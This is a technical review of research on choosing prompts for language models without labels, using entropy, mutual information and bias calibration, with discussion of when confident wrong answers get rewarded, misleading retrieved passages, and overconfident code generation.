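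The prompts with the highest local entropy and those with the lowest perplexity both had a lower average F1 than the candidates as a whole, so choosing by either score was worse than picking at random. A prompt has low perplexity when the model assigns high probability to the prompt's own text. An earlier study reported good results for perplexity, but it always put the input at the start of the prompt, and Yang and colleagues suspect that the results differ because their own prompts had more varied formats. *Label Set Optimization via Activation Distribution Kurtosis for Zero-shot Classification* (2024) also found no significant correlation between perplexity and performance when the label names varied, on two-label tasks with Flan-T5-xl and Llama 3 8B.

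The poor result for local entropy seems to contradict the 9.6% gain. The invented texts are a more likely cause than the solved examples. Some invented texts have no clear label, so a model can reasonably be undecided about them, whereas a prompt that leaves the model undecided about real questions is usually a bad one. Solved examples probably don't explain the difference, because Yang and colleagues also tested different orders of solved examples and found a similar overall trend.

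The main averages over the 13 datasets were:

| How the prompt is chosen | F1 | Share of the oracle's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Global entropy, the best of the existing scores | 0.5965 | 87.79% |
| Global entropy minus the entropy on each question | 0.6454 | 94.98% |
| Oracle prompt | 0.6795 | 100% |

The prompt chosen by global entropy is still 8.3 points below the best one. The combined score in the second row chooses a new prompt for every question, so its 94.98% doesn't show how well it would choose one prompt for a whole task. The best result for a single prompt came from also correcting the model's probabilities.

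### Correcting a bias towards one answer

When a prompt tilts the model towards one answer, the remedy is to estimate how probable each answer is under that prompt in general, and divide by it:

q(y | x, t) ∝ p(y | x, t) / b(y | t)

Here b(y | t) is the estimate of the general bias, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Yang and colleagues show that three corrections differ mainly in how they estimate b:

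| Correction | Where b comes from | Extra predictions per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual calibration | The average over "N/A", "[MASK]" and a blank | 3 |
| Domain-conditional pointwise mutual information | The prompt with no specific input | 1 |
| Calibration by marginalization | The average over all the real questions | None |

They took the first two from earlier work and proposed the third. The third needs no extra model runs, because computing a selection score already requires running every prompt on every question.

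With two labels, the correction only moves the cut-off. If b gives "positive" a probability of r, the corrected answer is "positive" when p/r > (1 − p)/(1 − r), which simplifies to p > r. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) also describes the corrections as different choices of reference point.

The tilted prompt from the previous section gives "positive" a probability of 0.99 on positive reviews and 0.73 on negative ones, so with the usual cut-off of 0.5, the model calls every review positive. If half the reviews are positive, the average probability is 0.86, and using that as the cut-off separates the two kinds perfectly. The probability the model gives "positive" on a blank input would work as a cut-off only if it fell between 0.73 and 0.99. If it were 0.60, the model would still call every review positive.

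This may be why the two older corrections made prompt selection worse, however Yang and colleagues applied them, and often made the answers worse too. Marginalization, by contrast, improved the answers for more than half of the prompts on all 13 datasets, and for nearly all the prompts on seven of them.

A user can apply the correction to the answers, to the selection score, or to both. Correcting only the answers improved every selection method's results. Correcting both worked best for mutual information computed from all tokens, whose chosen prompt reached an F1 of 0.6757, or 96.85% of the oracle prompt's F1 with corrected answers (0.6977). Yang and colleagues also report it as 99.44% of the oracle's F1 without correction, but that comparison favors the method because only its answers were corrected. When they repeated the selection with random subsets of 50 prompts, this method was also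 among the most stable.

Correcting only the selection score consistently made the choice worse. An invented example suggests why. Suppose the alternative to the tilted prompt is a neutral one that gives the right label 0.80 on every review:

| | Mutual information, uncorrected | Mutual information, corrected | Accuracy, uncorrected answers | Accuracy, corrected answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | 0.193 | 0.193 | 100% | 100% |
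| Tilted prompt | 0.085 | 0.243 | 50% | 100% |

Prompt selection and answering have to use the same probabilities. The correction makes the tilted prompt look better than the neutral one, which does no harm if the user also corrects the answers. If the user leaves the answers uncorrected, accuracy drops to 50%.

Other researchers have since tested the same idea under the name "batch calibration", and *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (2025) gives the same formula for it. *RBCorr* (2026) found that batch calibration generally raised accuracy more than contextual calibration. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same on several datasets, but batch calibration struggled where multi-token label names caused a strong bias. Neither comparison tested whether the correction helps to choose a prompt.

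The method needs a batch of questions from the task. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* reports that the method's inventors list this as its main limitation. It is a small problem for prompt selection, since the user needs the batch anyway. Uneven labels are a bigger problem. Suppose 90% of reviews are positive, and a good prompt gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 on most positive reviews and 0.1 on negative ones. The average is then about 0.82, so the correction changes a mildly positive review with a probability of 0.75 to "negative". Yang and colleagues acknowledge that both marginalization and the scores that reward balanced answers have trouble when the imbalance is extreme.

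### How far the results reach

Besides the very unbalanced datasets, Yang and colleagues left out those on which every prompt did worse than guessing. Applying that filter requires labels, so someone without them may unknowingly be choosing among 20 useless prompts, as on WiC. The scores rank the prompts but don't show whether the best one is any good. Sorensen and colleagues warn about this, and advise using their method only with some idea of how much mutual information a task needs before accuracy is high enough.

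All three papers also used narrow tasks, in which the model picked an answer from a list or supplied one word. None tested long answers or problems that the model reasons through before answering.

The evidence is also limited because all three papers tested base models, including the ten in Yang and colleagues' study. Post-training has since made models more accurate but usually more overconfident, and many commercial services no longer return the probabilities needed to calculate these scores.

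One way around the last problem is to choose the prompt on an open model and use it on a closed one. Sorensen and colleagues had each of their eight models choose a template for every model, including itself, and only one of the 64 pairings did worse than the average template. *Mind Your Format* (2024) compared the ten best prompt formats for each of 19 models and found very little overlap. Both results can hold, because a template can be above average on two models without being among the ten best on either. Choosing a template on another model may be good enough to avoid a bad one when the candidates are as varied as those of Sorensen and colleagues, but not to find the best one. The order of solved examples transfers even less well. Lu and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.05 between how well different orders worked on the smaller GPT-3 and how well they worked on the larger.

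### Tests on newer models

A literature search found no repeat of the template-selection experiments on models released in 2025 or 2026. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) still cites the 2022 experiments as the evidence that mutual information works. The later tests concern the order of solved examples and use models from 2024 or earlier.

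Batorski and Swoboda (2026), in *PLR*, compared ordering methods on five classification datasets with between 4 and 32 examples in the prompt. They included local and global entropy, along with a method that tries random orders and keeps the one with the highest accuracy on labelled questions. These are the average changes in accuracy from leaving the examples in their original order, in percentage points:

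| | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Local entropy | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| Global entropy | −0.1 | +1.0 |
| Accuracy on labelled questions | +1.9 | +2.6 |

Better orders could be found with labelled questions, but the entropy scores mostly missed them. This isn't a clean replication, though, because Batorski and Swoboda describe both scores as favouring orders that make the model confident, whereas Lu and colleagues chose the orders with the highest entropy. If their program follows this description, the table shows that low entropy is a weak guide on these models, but it does not test the original method.

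Bhope, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2025), in *OptiSeq*, tested another variant on five instruction-tuned models, including Llama 3 70B. For each input, they chose the example order with the median entropy out of six. Compared with a random order, the change in accuracy ranged from −0.9 to +2.5 points on news topics and film ratings, and from −0.1 to +7.7 points on choosing and ordering software tool calls. Since this rule avoids both extremes, the gains don't show whether high or low entropy is better.

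*LAMPO* (2024) reports the more favourable result. Its method used global entropy, as Lu and colleagues defined it, on tasks where the labels form a scale, such as star ratings, and generally beat ordinary prompting with solved examples. Because global entropy ignores how confident the model is in its top answers, it may hold up better after post-training than the other scores, but none of these experiments tested that directly.

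## Does it work to trust whichever prompt is most confident on each question?

Choosing the lowest-entropy prompt separately for each question helps mainly on tasks where the model's most common answer is usually right. In the main test, on GPT-3.5, it reduced errors on two datasets but not on a third, where every prompt failed more than half the time. The procedure takes many model runs per question, and part of the benefit probably comes from repeated sampling rather than the choice of prompt. Later studies, mainly on models from 2024, found mixed evidence that entropy tracks accuracy, and most compared something other than prompts.

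### The procedure and its cost

Per-question selection by entropy has four steps:

1. Insert the question into every prompt and run each prompt several times, at a temperature above zero.
2. Extract the final answer from each response.
3. Compute the entropy of the answers separately for each prompt.
4. Return the most common answer from the prompt with the lowest entropy.

Suppose three prompts ask which planet has the shortest day, and each runs ten times. Prompt A produces Jupiter six times and Saturn four times, for an entropy of 0.67 nats. Prompt B's answers split nine to one, for an entropy of 0.33, and prompt C's split five, three and two, for an entropy of 1.03. The procedure picks prompt B because it has the lowest entropy, and returns its most common answer, Jupiter. It may choose a different prompt on the next question.

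For each question, this method requires as many complete responses as the number of prompts times the number of runs per prompt. Twenty prompts with 20 runs each require 400.

Running each prompt only a few times is risky. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model is equally likely to give either one under all 20 prompts. With five runs per prompt, there is a 72% chance that at least one prompt produces the same answer five times, and the procedure will return that answer as if the model were certain of it. With 20 runs per prompt, the chance that at least one prompt produces the same answer every time is about 1 in 26,000.

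### Twenty prompts on GPT-3.5

In *Diversity Measures*, Ngu, Lee and Shakarian (2023) tested the procedure on GPT-3.5 with 20 prompts and 20 runs of each. The three datasets were multiple-choice commonsense questions, mathematical word problems, and last-letter tasks, in which the model joins the last letters of several words. Each prompt contained 30 solved examples drawn at random from the dataset, and the test set was 100 other questions.

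| Dataset | Prompts beaten, out of 20 | Failures compared with the average prompt | Difference in failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions | 19 | 14% fewer | 4 points lower |
| Word problems | 19 | 45% fewer | 17 points lower |
| Last letters | 6 | 1.6% more | 1 point higher |

On the commonsense questions, selecting the most confident prompt for each question tied with the oracle prompt and beat all the others. On the last-letter tasks, all 20 prompts failed more than half the time.

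The test sets are so small that a four-point difference is four questions, and the loss on the last-letter tasks is a single question. The size of the gain on word problems is also unclear. If a 45% reduction amounts to 17 points, selection failed on about 21% of the questions, but the same paper reports 31% in a later experiment with the same method and dataset.

The experiment also wasn't entirely label-free, because the 20 prompts contained up to 600 solved examples between them. Someone with that many labelled questions could have measured each prompt's accuracy directly.

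Selection often needed fewer prompts. It reached a stable failure rate below the average with only five prompts on the commonsense questions and two on the word problems, which reduces the number of responses needed per question to 100 and 40, respectively. On the word problems, combining worked reasoning (solved examples that included their equations) with entropy selection among only three prompts cut failures by more than 30% compared with either technique alone.

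Ngu and colleagues tried two other measures of how much the answers vary. Gini impurity, which is 1 minus the sum of the answers' squared shares, worked about as well as entropy. The second measure was how widely the answers scatter once converted to numbers, as in the paraphrasing experiments on Llama 2. Choosing prompts by this measure did 18% worse than the average prompt on the word problems. They suggest this is because answers that differ only by a minus sign look alike as text but mean very different things.

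They also report a strong relation between entropy and failure at a temperature of 0.7, with R², the share of the variation that a fitted line accounts for, between 0.80 and 0.98. These values come from cumulative plots, where each point is the failure rate for all questions above or below some entropy. Each point covers at least 100 questions, so neighbouring points share most of their data and random variation largely averages out.

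Averaging over groups can make a weak relationship look strong. Suppose we sort questions by entropy into ten equal groups, and the failure rate rises evenly from 40% in the lowest-entropy group to 60% in the highest. The ten points lie on a line, so their R² is 1, but entropy accounts for less than 2% of the variation in which individual questions fail.

The R² values also come from comparing different questions, whereas choosing a prompt means comparing prompts on the same question. *LODESTAR* (2026), which chooses among retrieved passages, makes the same distinction.

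### When the most common answer is wrong

Repeated runs show which answer the model gives most often and how consistently it gives it. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and one prompt leads to the right one 95% of the time while another does so only 5% of the time. Both prompts have an entropy of 0.20 nats, but the most common answer in 20 runs is almost certainly right for the first and almost certainly wrong for the second. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) avoids training on problems that a model nearly always solves or always gets wrong, because entropy is already low in both cases.

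With two answers, the prompt with the lowest entropy is the one whose chance of being right is farthest from 50%, in either direction. The effect on accuracy depends on how many questions are easy for the model. This invented example gives the chance of a right answer under three prompts:

| | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C | Lowest entropy | Its most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 95% | 70% | 40% | A | Right |
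| Hard questions | 5% | 30% | 60% | A | Wrong |

Someone who picks a prompt at random and takes its most common answer over many runs will be right on two-thirds of the easy questions and one-third of the hard ones. If 70% of the questions are easy, choosing by entropy is 70% accurate and choosing at random is 57% accurate. If only 40% are easy, choosing by entropy is 40% accurate and choosing at random is 47% accurate. The two methods are equally accurate when half the questions are easy.

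This fits the results on GPT-3.5, where selection helped on the two easier datasets and not on the last-letter tasks. But when there are many possible answers, the right one can be the most common with far less than 50% of the runs, provided the wrong answers are scattered. The last-letter tasks allow many wrong answers, so the lack of any gain suggests that GPT-3.5 often repeated the same mistake.

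A user can't tell from the entropies alone whether a task meets this condition. A small labelled sample would help, because the user could check how often the most common answer is right.

### How much comes from choosing the prompt?

To avoid running every prompt, *Who Knows the Answer?* (Gerych, Rizk and colleagues, 2024) predicts confidence on a new question instead of measuring it. The method, which needs no labels, first samples several responses to each training question from every combination of model and prompt. It measures confidence as the average word overlap between the responses. High overlap, like low entropy, indicates that the runs agree. For a new question, small regression models predict each combination's confidence from its confidence on the most similar training questions. The system then runs only the combination with the highest prediction, samples several responses,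 and returns the one that overlaps most with the others.

They tested four open models, the largest of which was BLOOM with 176 billion parameters, on trivia, on questions that need several steps of reasoning, and on turning statements into questions. Each dataset had six prompts, each with three solved examples. When the system chose among prompts for one model at a time, the average accuracies over the 12 pairs of model and dataset were:

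| How the answer is chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average over all the prompts | 46.2% |
| One prompt for the whole task, by average confidence | 51.6% |
| A prompt for each question, by predicted confidence | 52.0% |
| A prompt for each question, by measured confidence | 55.4% |
| By predicted confidence, keeping the most typical response | 59.1% |
| By measured confidence, keeping the most typical response | 59.8% |

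Choosing a prompt for each question by predicted confidence was only 0.4 points better than using one prompt throughout. Choosing by measured confidence gained 3.8 points, but it requires running every prompt. Keeping the most typical of several responses added another 7.1 points to the method that uses predicted confidence. About two-fifths of that gain came from MPT-30B's accuracy at turning statements into questions, which rose from 45.65% to 79.50%.

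Gerych and colleagues don't report the accuracy of using one fixed prompt and taking the most typical of several responses, so the table doesn't show how much choosing a prompt for each question adds to that. The accuracies are also approximate, because a response counted as right if its word overlap with the reference answer was high enough. Confidence was based on the same overlap measure.

When the system could choose among models as well as prompts, choosing by measured confidence sometimes lowered accuracy. On the reasoning questions, it scored 61.60%, compared with 68.35% for always using the model and prompt with the highest average confidence. Measured confidence had beaten the fixed prompt on the same questions when each of the four models was tested on its own. The likely reason for the difference is that the models were overconfident by different amounts, so their confidence levels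 weren't comparable. Choosing by predicted confidence did better, at 69.00%. The researchers suggest that the prediction smooths out cases where a model is unusually confident about one question but unsure about similar ones.

Simple voting, which takes the most common answer, is a strong alternative to any of these methods. Guo, Tsai and Lin (2025), in *Can Uncertainty Metrics Guide Search?*, kept the prompt fixed, grouped the sampled responses by answer and returned the group with the lowest uncertainty. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 150 questions from each of four datasets. Choosing by uncertainty generally beat picking an answer at random but lost to voting. Semantic entropy was the best of their six measures, with 46.0% accuracy on mathematics and 71.9% on trivia.

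A user who has already collected 400 answers from 20 prompts could also return the most common answer overall, without querying the model again. Ngu and colleagues compared choosing by entropy with using individual prompts, but not with this pooled vote, so it is unclear whether choosing by entropy improves on the vote.

### Choosing worked examples with ZEUS

*Enhancing Zero-shot Chain of Thought Prompting via Uncertainty-Guided Strategy Selection* (Kumar, Mendke and colleagues, 2025) presents the most favourable evidence, although its method, ZEUS, chooses a prompt for the whole task rather than for each question. ZEUS collects 15 answers to each of a set of unlabelled questions, varying the temperature, the wording of the question and phrases such as "Let's think step by step". It uses the entropy of these answers to estimate the question's difficulty. It then builds seven candidate sets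 of worked examples from different ranges of difficulty, using solutions the model wrote itself.

To choose among the seven sets, ZEUS puts each one in the prompt, has the model answer the unlabelled questions repeatedly, and keeps the set with the lowest average entropy. This takes a lot of computation, but ZEUS does it only once per task. After that, each new question needs only one response.

Kumar and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4o, on four reasoning datasets. In 17 of the 20 combinations, the set with the lowest entropy was as accurate as the best of the seven sets. In the other three, it was at most 1.1 percentage points less accurate. A random choice would pick the best set about three times in 20. The lowest-entropy sets also beat Auto-CoT, an earlier method that picks varied examples without considering entropy, in all 20 combinations, by an average of 5.1 points.

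This result is much better than those from ordering solved examples by entropy on instruction-tuned models. One possible reason is that ZEUS measures the entropy of final answers across several complete runs, whereas the answer usually has almost no entropy after a single chain of reasoning. Another is that the seven sets contain different examples, so choosing between them may have offered more room for improvement than reordering the same examples.

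But the best of seven candidates isn't necessarily a good prompt. On a dataset about what people know and believe, GPT-4o scored 72.8% with the set of examples ZEUS chose and 84.2% with examples written by people.

Low entropy also wasn't a good criterion for choosing the examples in a prompt. For GPT-4o, example sets built from the lowest-entropy questions did worst on three of the four datasets, and sets built from harder questions did best on those three. A prompt made of difficult examples can still lower the entropy of the answers to new questions.

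### Does entropy track accuracy on newer models?

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 examine the link between entropy and accuracy, mainly on models released in 2024. None repeats the procedure of choosing among competing prompts for each question, but they test parts of the assumption behind it.

In *How Chain-of-Thought Works?*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy of the answer options at the point where a model states its answer. They used three Gemma 2 models and Llama 2 13B on three datasets with fixed options. Entropy was lower on questions the models answered correctly than on questions they got wrong. They also compared two prompts over each whole task, one with worked reasoning in its examples and one with only the answers. The reasoning prompt had much lower entropy. On another model, Llama 3.1 8B, it raised accuracy from 31% to 50% on algebra questions and from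 46% to 100% on tracking coin flips.

The comparison between prompts is weak evidence that entropy can identify the better one, since even wrong reasoning lowers the entropy at the answer.

*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) also casts doubt on measuring entropy at the answer's tokens. Across responses to different problems, entropy correlated with accuracy much more strongly in the last part of a response than in the first. But the correlation was low for the tokens of the final answer, even counting earlier mentions of the same answer.

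*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports a rank correlation of only 0.07 between "prompt entropy" and accuracy, averaged over three sets of mathematics problems, with accuracy measured from 64 responses per problem. Each "prompt" is one problem, so the comparison is between questions. Prompt entropy appears to measure how predictable the problem's own text is to the model, because the paper treats it separately from the entropy of responses. The result suggests that a problem with predictable text isn't necessarily easy, but it doesn't test whether a model is more often right when its answers agree.

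The same paper measures the entropy of responses, but compares one model at different stages of training on mathematics. The rank correlation between entropy and average score ranged from −0.89 on programming to 0.63 on following instructions, and was between −0.15 and 0.42 on the five mathematics benchmarks. So even with one model and one measure, lower entropy went with better scores on some tasks and worse scores on others.

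Entropy can also stay flat while accuracy changes greatly. Gamal Eldin (2026), in *Descriptive versus Regulatory Uncertainty in Bounded Predictive Systems*, gave GPT-4o mini 1,000 problems at each of three levels of difficulty and averaged the entropy over all the tokens in its responses:

| Problems | Average token entropy (nats) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 0.172 | 95.0% |
| Competition mathematics, middle level | 0.167 | 81.9% |
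| Competition mathematics, hardest level | 0.186 | 61.8% |

Accuracy fell by 33 points from the easiest problems to the hardest, while entropy rose by only 0.014 nats. Llama 3.1 70B showed a similar pattern on physics tasks. Its accuracy was 100%, 67% and 17% on three types of task, with entropies between 0.09 and 0.10, but there were only six tasks of each type.

This compares types of task rather than individual questions. As Gamal Eldin points out, it doesn't show whether entropy separates right responses from wrong ones within a type. If the average entropy of right responses were the same at every difficulty level, and likewise for wrong responses, the figures for the easiest and hardest problems would imply a difference of about 0.04 nats between right and wrong responses. But the averages may differ across levels for other reasons. For example, solutions to hard problems might contain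 more standard algebra, which would lower their token entropy and hide a larger difference. A user therefore can't set one threshold for average token entropy and expect it to mean the same accuracy on every kind of task.

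## How do confident wrong answers come to be rewarded?

Choosing the prompt with the lowest entropy rewards a wrong answer when a prompt that leads to a mistake produces lower entropy than every prompt that leads to the correct answer. With a fixed set of prompts, this can happen because a prompt contains or suggests a false claim, because the model has learned a misconception that persists through every rewording, or because an instruction makes the model commit to an answer it would otherwise give with low confidence. In the main experiment on misleading text, choosing by entropy still improved the average answer, but it did so by avoiding useless text. It picked misleading text about as often as random choice would.

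The cause determines what could help. If one prompt contains a false fact, another may still draw out the right answer, and a better selection rule could find it. If the model holds the misconception under every wording, no choice of prompt helps, and low entropy only makes the wrong answer look safe. An instruction to commit lowers entropy without adding any knowledge, so a poor prompt can beat a better one. (A prompt under which the model gives the same answer to every question is a cruder case, and searching for low-entropy prompts can create further errors.)

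### Ten passages for the same question

*LODESTAR* tested lowest-entropy selection on prompts that sometimes contained misleading text. It used retrieval-augmented question answering, in which a search program finds passages that may contain the answer and adds them to the prompt. For each of 5,008 questions from five datasets, the program retrieved ten Wikipedia passages. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered the question once with each passage in the prompt. The selection rule kept the answer whose first token had the lowest entropy.

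To see what the rule was choosing, the researchers sorted the passages. A passage counted as supporting if the model's answer from it exactly matched the answer key, and as misleading if two other language models both judged it to be so. The rest were neutral. These are the averages over the five datasets, where F1 measures the overlap in words between the answer and the key:

| How the passage is chosen | F1 | Exact matches | Misleading passages chosen |
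|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.3271 | 23.5% | 28.9% |
| The search program's top result | 0.4769 | 36.0% | – |
| Lowest entropy | 0.5148 | 40.4% | 30.3% |
| Lowest entropy, with a learned sentence | 0.5339 | 41.4% | 26.0% |
| Best of the ten, in hindsight | 0.7288 | 58.8% | – |

Choosing the passage that gives the lowest answer entropy doesn't require an answer key. It closed 47% of the gap between a random passage and the best one, compared with 37% for the top search result.

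Even so, 59.6% of the answers it selected did not exactly match the answer key. That figure overstates the errors, because a correct answer can be worded differently from the key. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, accepted 61.3% of the selected answers as equivalent to the key. For 41.2% of the questions, none of the ten passages led to an exact match, so no selection rule could have found one.

The average conceals where the improvement came from. Since a supporting passage is one that leads to an exact match, the exact-match rates show roughly how often each rule picked one, and the remaining shares follow by subtraction:

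| | Supporting | Misleading | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 23.5% | 28.9% | 47.6% |
| Lowest entropy | 40.4% | 30.3% | 29.3% |

The whole gain came from replacing neutral passages with supporting ones. A rule that detected only whether a passage offered some answer would have raised the shares of supporting and misleading passages by the same proportion, so selecting for low entropy does favour true passages over false ones to some extent. But it doesn't protect a user who worries mainly about false information.

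The rule chose misleading passages only slightly more often than chance, and not on every dataset. The difference was about three points on Natural Questions, EntityQuestions and WebQuestions, and practically zero on TriviaQA. On SQuAD, the rule chose misleading passages 2.5 points less often than chance.

*LODESTAR* also reports that the model's average first-token entropy was 1.22 nats on misleading passages and 1.33 on all the others. The others include neutral passages, many of which probably leave the model guessing, so these averages don't show that false passages generally make the model surer than true ones. That does happen on individual questions. In one example, the entropy was 0.0013 on a misleading passage and 0.0021 on a supporting one, so the rule kept the wrong answer.

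The gain over the top search result also depends on the model. On Natural Questions, the same rule gave Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-9B no statistically significant advantage.

This experiment varied the context as well as the wording. Unlike a neutral paraphrase, a passage can give the model new information, so the rates don't apply to choosing among paraphrased templates. They are more relevant to templates that include background information, hints or solved examples, any of which may contain mistakes.

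### A sentence that makes the model doubt

As a remedy, *LODESTAR* inserts one fixed sentence, presented as an expert's analysis, between the passage and the question. The sentence warns that the passage may be about something that only resembles the question's subject, and that its information may be outdated, fictional or misattributed.

The warning sentence, which is the same for every passage, raised entropy by 0.258 nats on average when the model's answer from the passage was wrong, but by only 0.007 when the answer was right. A general warning apparently makes the model less certain when the passage is a poor match for the question, and has little effect when the match is good.

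A small language model found the sentence by reinforcement learning, which means it proposed many candidates and received a reward for each. Let D(s) be the average entropy on a question's misleading passages minus the average on its supporting passages, with sentence s in the prompt. The reward was the increase in this difference, averaged over questions:

reward(s) = D(s) − D(no sentence)

With the learned sentence, the rule chose misleading passages 26.0% of the time, below chance, and F1 rose to 0.5339. Exact matches rose by only about one point, but GPT-4o accepted 64.4% of the answers, up from 61.3%.

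Using the sentence doesn't require known answers, but training it did. The researchers used the answers to 1,939 questions to identify supporting passages, and the two judge models to identify misleading ones. Passages can't simply be compared by their accuracy on those questions, as templates can, because each question has different passages. The training questions all came from Natural Questions, but the sentence also improved F1 on the other four datasets. It was less reliable across models, and a sentence trained for one model sometimes lowered another model's F1, by up to 0.019.

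### Reasoning that starts from a false claim

Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, measured how misleading text affects entropy and the probability of the right answer. They tested five open vision-language models, all trained from the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning, on multiple-choice questions about images, such as which side of an object faces the camera. In one condition, they began the model's reasoning with a false claim that pointed to a wrong option. In another, they put a false caption in the prompt.

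In two of the models, VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1, the false reasoning drove the probability of the right option close to zero, while entropy changed only moderately and usually rose. Someone choosing the prompt with lower entropy would therefore often have kept the ordinary prompt over the misleading one, but the small difference in entropy gave little indication of how much less accurate the misleading prompt was.

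In a third condition, Zhao and colleagues suppressed the reasoning by supplying a short, empty thought. Entropy was highest in this condition, but the probability of the right option stayed close to its ordinary level. The lowest-entropy rule would therefore tend to pick a prompt with false reasoning over one with no reasoning. For one model, ViGoRL-Spatial, suppressing the reasoning improved accuracy on all five main datasets and raised entropy on all four for which the researchers report it.

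As in *LODESTAR*, a few words of doubt helped. Adding "But I think" after the false reasoning, or a disclaimer after the false caption, moved much of the probability back to the right option, which means the models still had the information needed to answer.

The closed models, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, lost less accuracy than the open models when Zhao and colleagues misled them, but they still lost some. The entropy measurements cover only the open models.

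### Mistakes that survive rewording

When a model has learned a popular mistake, there may be no misleading text to remove. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, studied this with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They compared semantic entropy with a correctness probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal numbers to predict whether an answer is right. The probe did far better on the misconceptions, but the two methods tied on ordinary questions. So semantic entropy seems to be weak mainly on questions that people, and therefore training texts, often get wrong.

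Larger models don't necessarily give fewer confident wrong answers. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) distinguishes errors that vary between samples from errors that the model repeats every time. As models grew, the varying errors became much rarer, but the repeated errors stayed as common or became more common. Suppose a small model makes 30 varying and 10 repeated errors per 100 questions, and a larger one makes 10 of each. The larger model is more accurate, but answer entropy can't detect half of its errors, compared with a quarter of the small model's.

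Other confident errors depend on the wording, though the prompts contain no false facts. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected trivia questions that a model consistently answered correctly when asked directly, then put a short preamble before each. One preamble has a child asking for help with a school project. The other describes two students, Alice and Bob, taking a test, and includes deliberate spelling mistakes. Some answers became wrong, and the researchers measured the model's certainty in each using the probability of the first answer token, its lead over the second most likely token, and semantic entropy.

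In the plotted models and datasets, between 10% and 40% of these errors were above the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Confident errors were a much smaller share of all answers. Because the threshold comes from comparing different questions under the same preamble, it doesn't show whether the model was surer of the wrong answer with the preamble than of the right answer without it. That difference would mislead someone choosing between the two prompts.

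The same questions tended to produce confident errors under both preambles. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, 27% of the questions with a confident error under at least one preamble had one under both, compared with less than 4% expected by chance. The wording triggers the error, but some questions are much more prone to it than others.

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) followed up with *HACK*, which classifies errors by whether the model encodes the right answer and whether it gives the wrong one with high certainty. To check the first distinction, they adjusted the model's internal computations to push it towards factual answers. This corrected up to 22% of the errors on questions the model could answer when asked directly, but less than 8% of those on questions it couldn't. Rewording a prompt probably has the same limit, since a neutral paraphrase can bring out only what the model already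 encodes.

Prompts that conflict with common knowledge don't always produce confident errors. *Absurd World* (2026) tested OpenAI and Google models on tasks whose rules depart from the real world, where falling back on familiar facts might have made the models confidently wrong. Wrong responses often had higher average entropy than right ones, and scores fell as entropy rose, though the relation was weaker on one of the two task types.

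### Confident failures in code

Code is a good test of confidence because running it shows fairly objectively whether it works. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, gave Python tasks from three benchmarks to four open code models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On two of the benchmarks, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, they tested how well 17 measures of uncertainty, including average token entropy, distinguished failing programs from passing ones. The best measure varied by model and benchmark, and its AUROC ranged from 0.598 to 0.696.

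They also ranked the programs by confidence or entropy and kept only the most certain ones. On MBPP+, a set of basic programming tasks, this sometimes worked well. The pass rate rose from 46.0% for all of CodeLlama's programs to 65.8% for the most confident 10%. QwenCoder's rose from 65.9% to 80.0% when they kept the most confident 25%. OpenCoder's stayed at about 71% when they kept 10%.

On BigCodeBench, which has 1,140 harder tasks involving software libraries, the same method removed every correct program written by CodeLlama and QwenCoder. None of either model's 114 most certain programs passed. If certainty had been unrelated to correctness, about seven of CodeLlama's and nine of QwenCoder's would have passed.

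It is unclear why. The failing programs from these two models varied much more in confidence than the passing ones, which could happen if some were unfinished or repetitive and so had text that was easy to predict. Some of QwenCoder's failures may also come from the format of its output, since it did nearly as well as OpenCoder on the other two benchmarks but passed only about a third as often on this one (8.2% against 23.8%).

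Instruction tuning, a form of post-training, made the models' wrong answers more confident. On MBPP+, the average token entropy of OpenCoder's failing programs fell from 0.48 to 0.24. The entropy of its passing programs shifted by a similar amount, so entropy still separated passing from failing programs only about as well as chance, with an AUROC of 0.49 before tuning and 0.52 after.

These results compare programs written for different tasks, not prompts for the same task. Another of their experiments is closer to prompt selection because they repeated each task, sampling 50 programs for each of the 378 tasks in MBPP+. Depending on the model, about 45 to 90 tasks still had no passing program. Most tasks were either solved reliably or never solved. On the unsolved tasks, choosing the most consistent answer would always have failed.

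### Instructions to commit and invitations to decline

The Alice and Bob preamble includes an instruction that guessing is better than leaving a question unanswered. This could turn a hesitant guess into a confident one, but confident errors also occurred with the child's preamble, which has no such instruction. Simhi and colleagues didn't set out to isolate the instruction's effect, which would require testing the same preamble with and without that sentence.

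The opposite instruction can also lower entropy. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) points out that refusals such as "I don't know" have low entropy, so entropy can't distinguish them from confident correct answers. Suppose a model is evenly split between Jupiter and Saturn, with an entropy of 0.69 nats. With a second prompt that tells it to say "I don't know" unless it is sure, it gives that reply a probability of 0.95 and each planet 0.025. The entropy drops to 0.23 nats, so the lowest-entropy rule would select the second prompt, which usually produces no answer. A user may well prefer a refusal to a guess, but should count refusals separately before comparing entropies, which can be done without an answer key.

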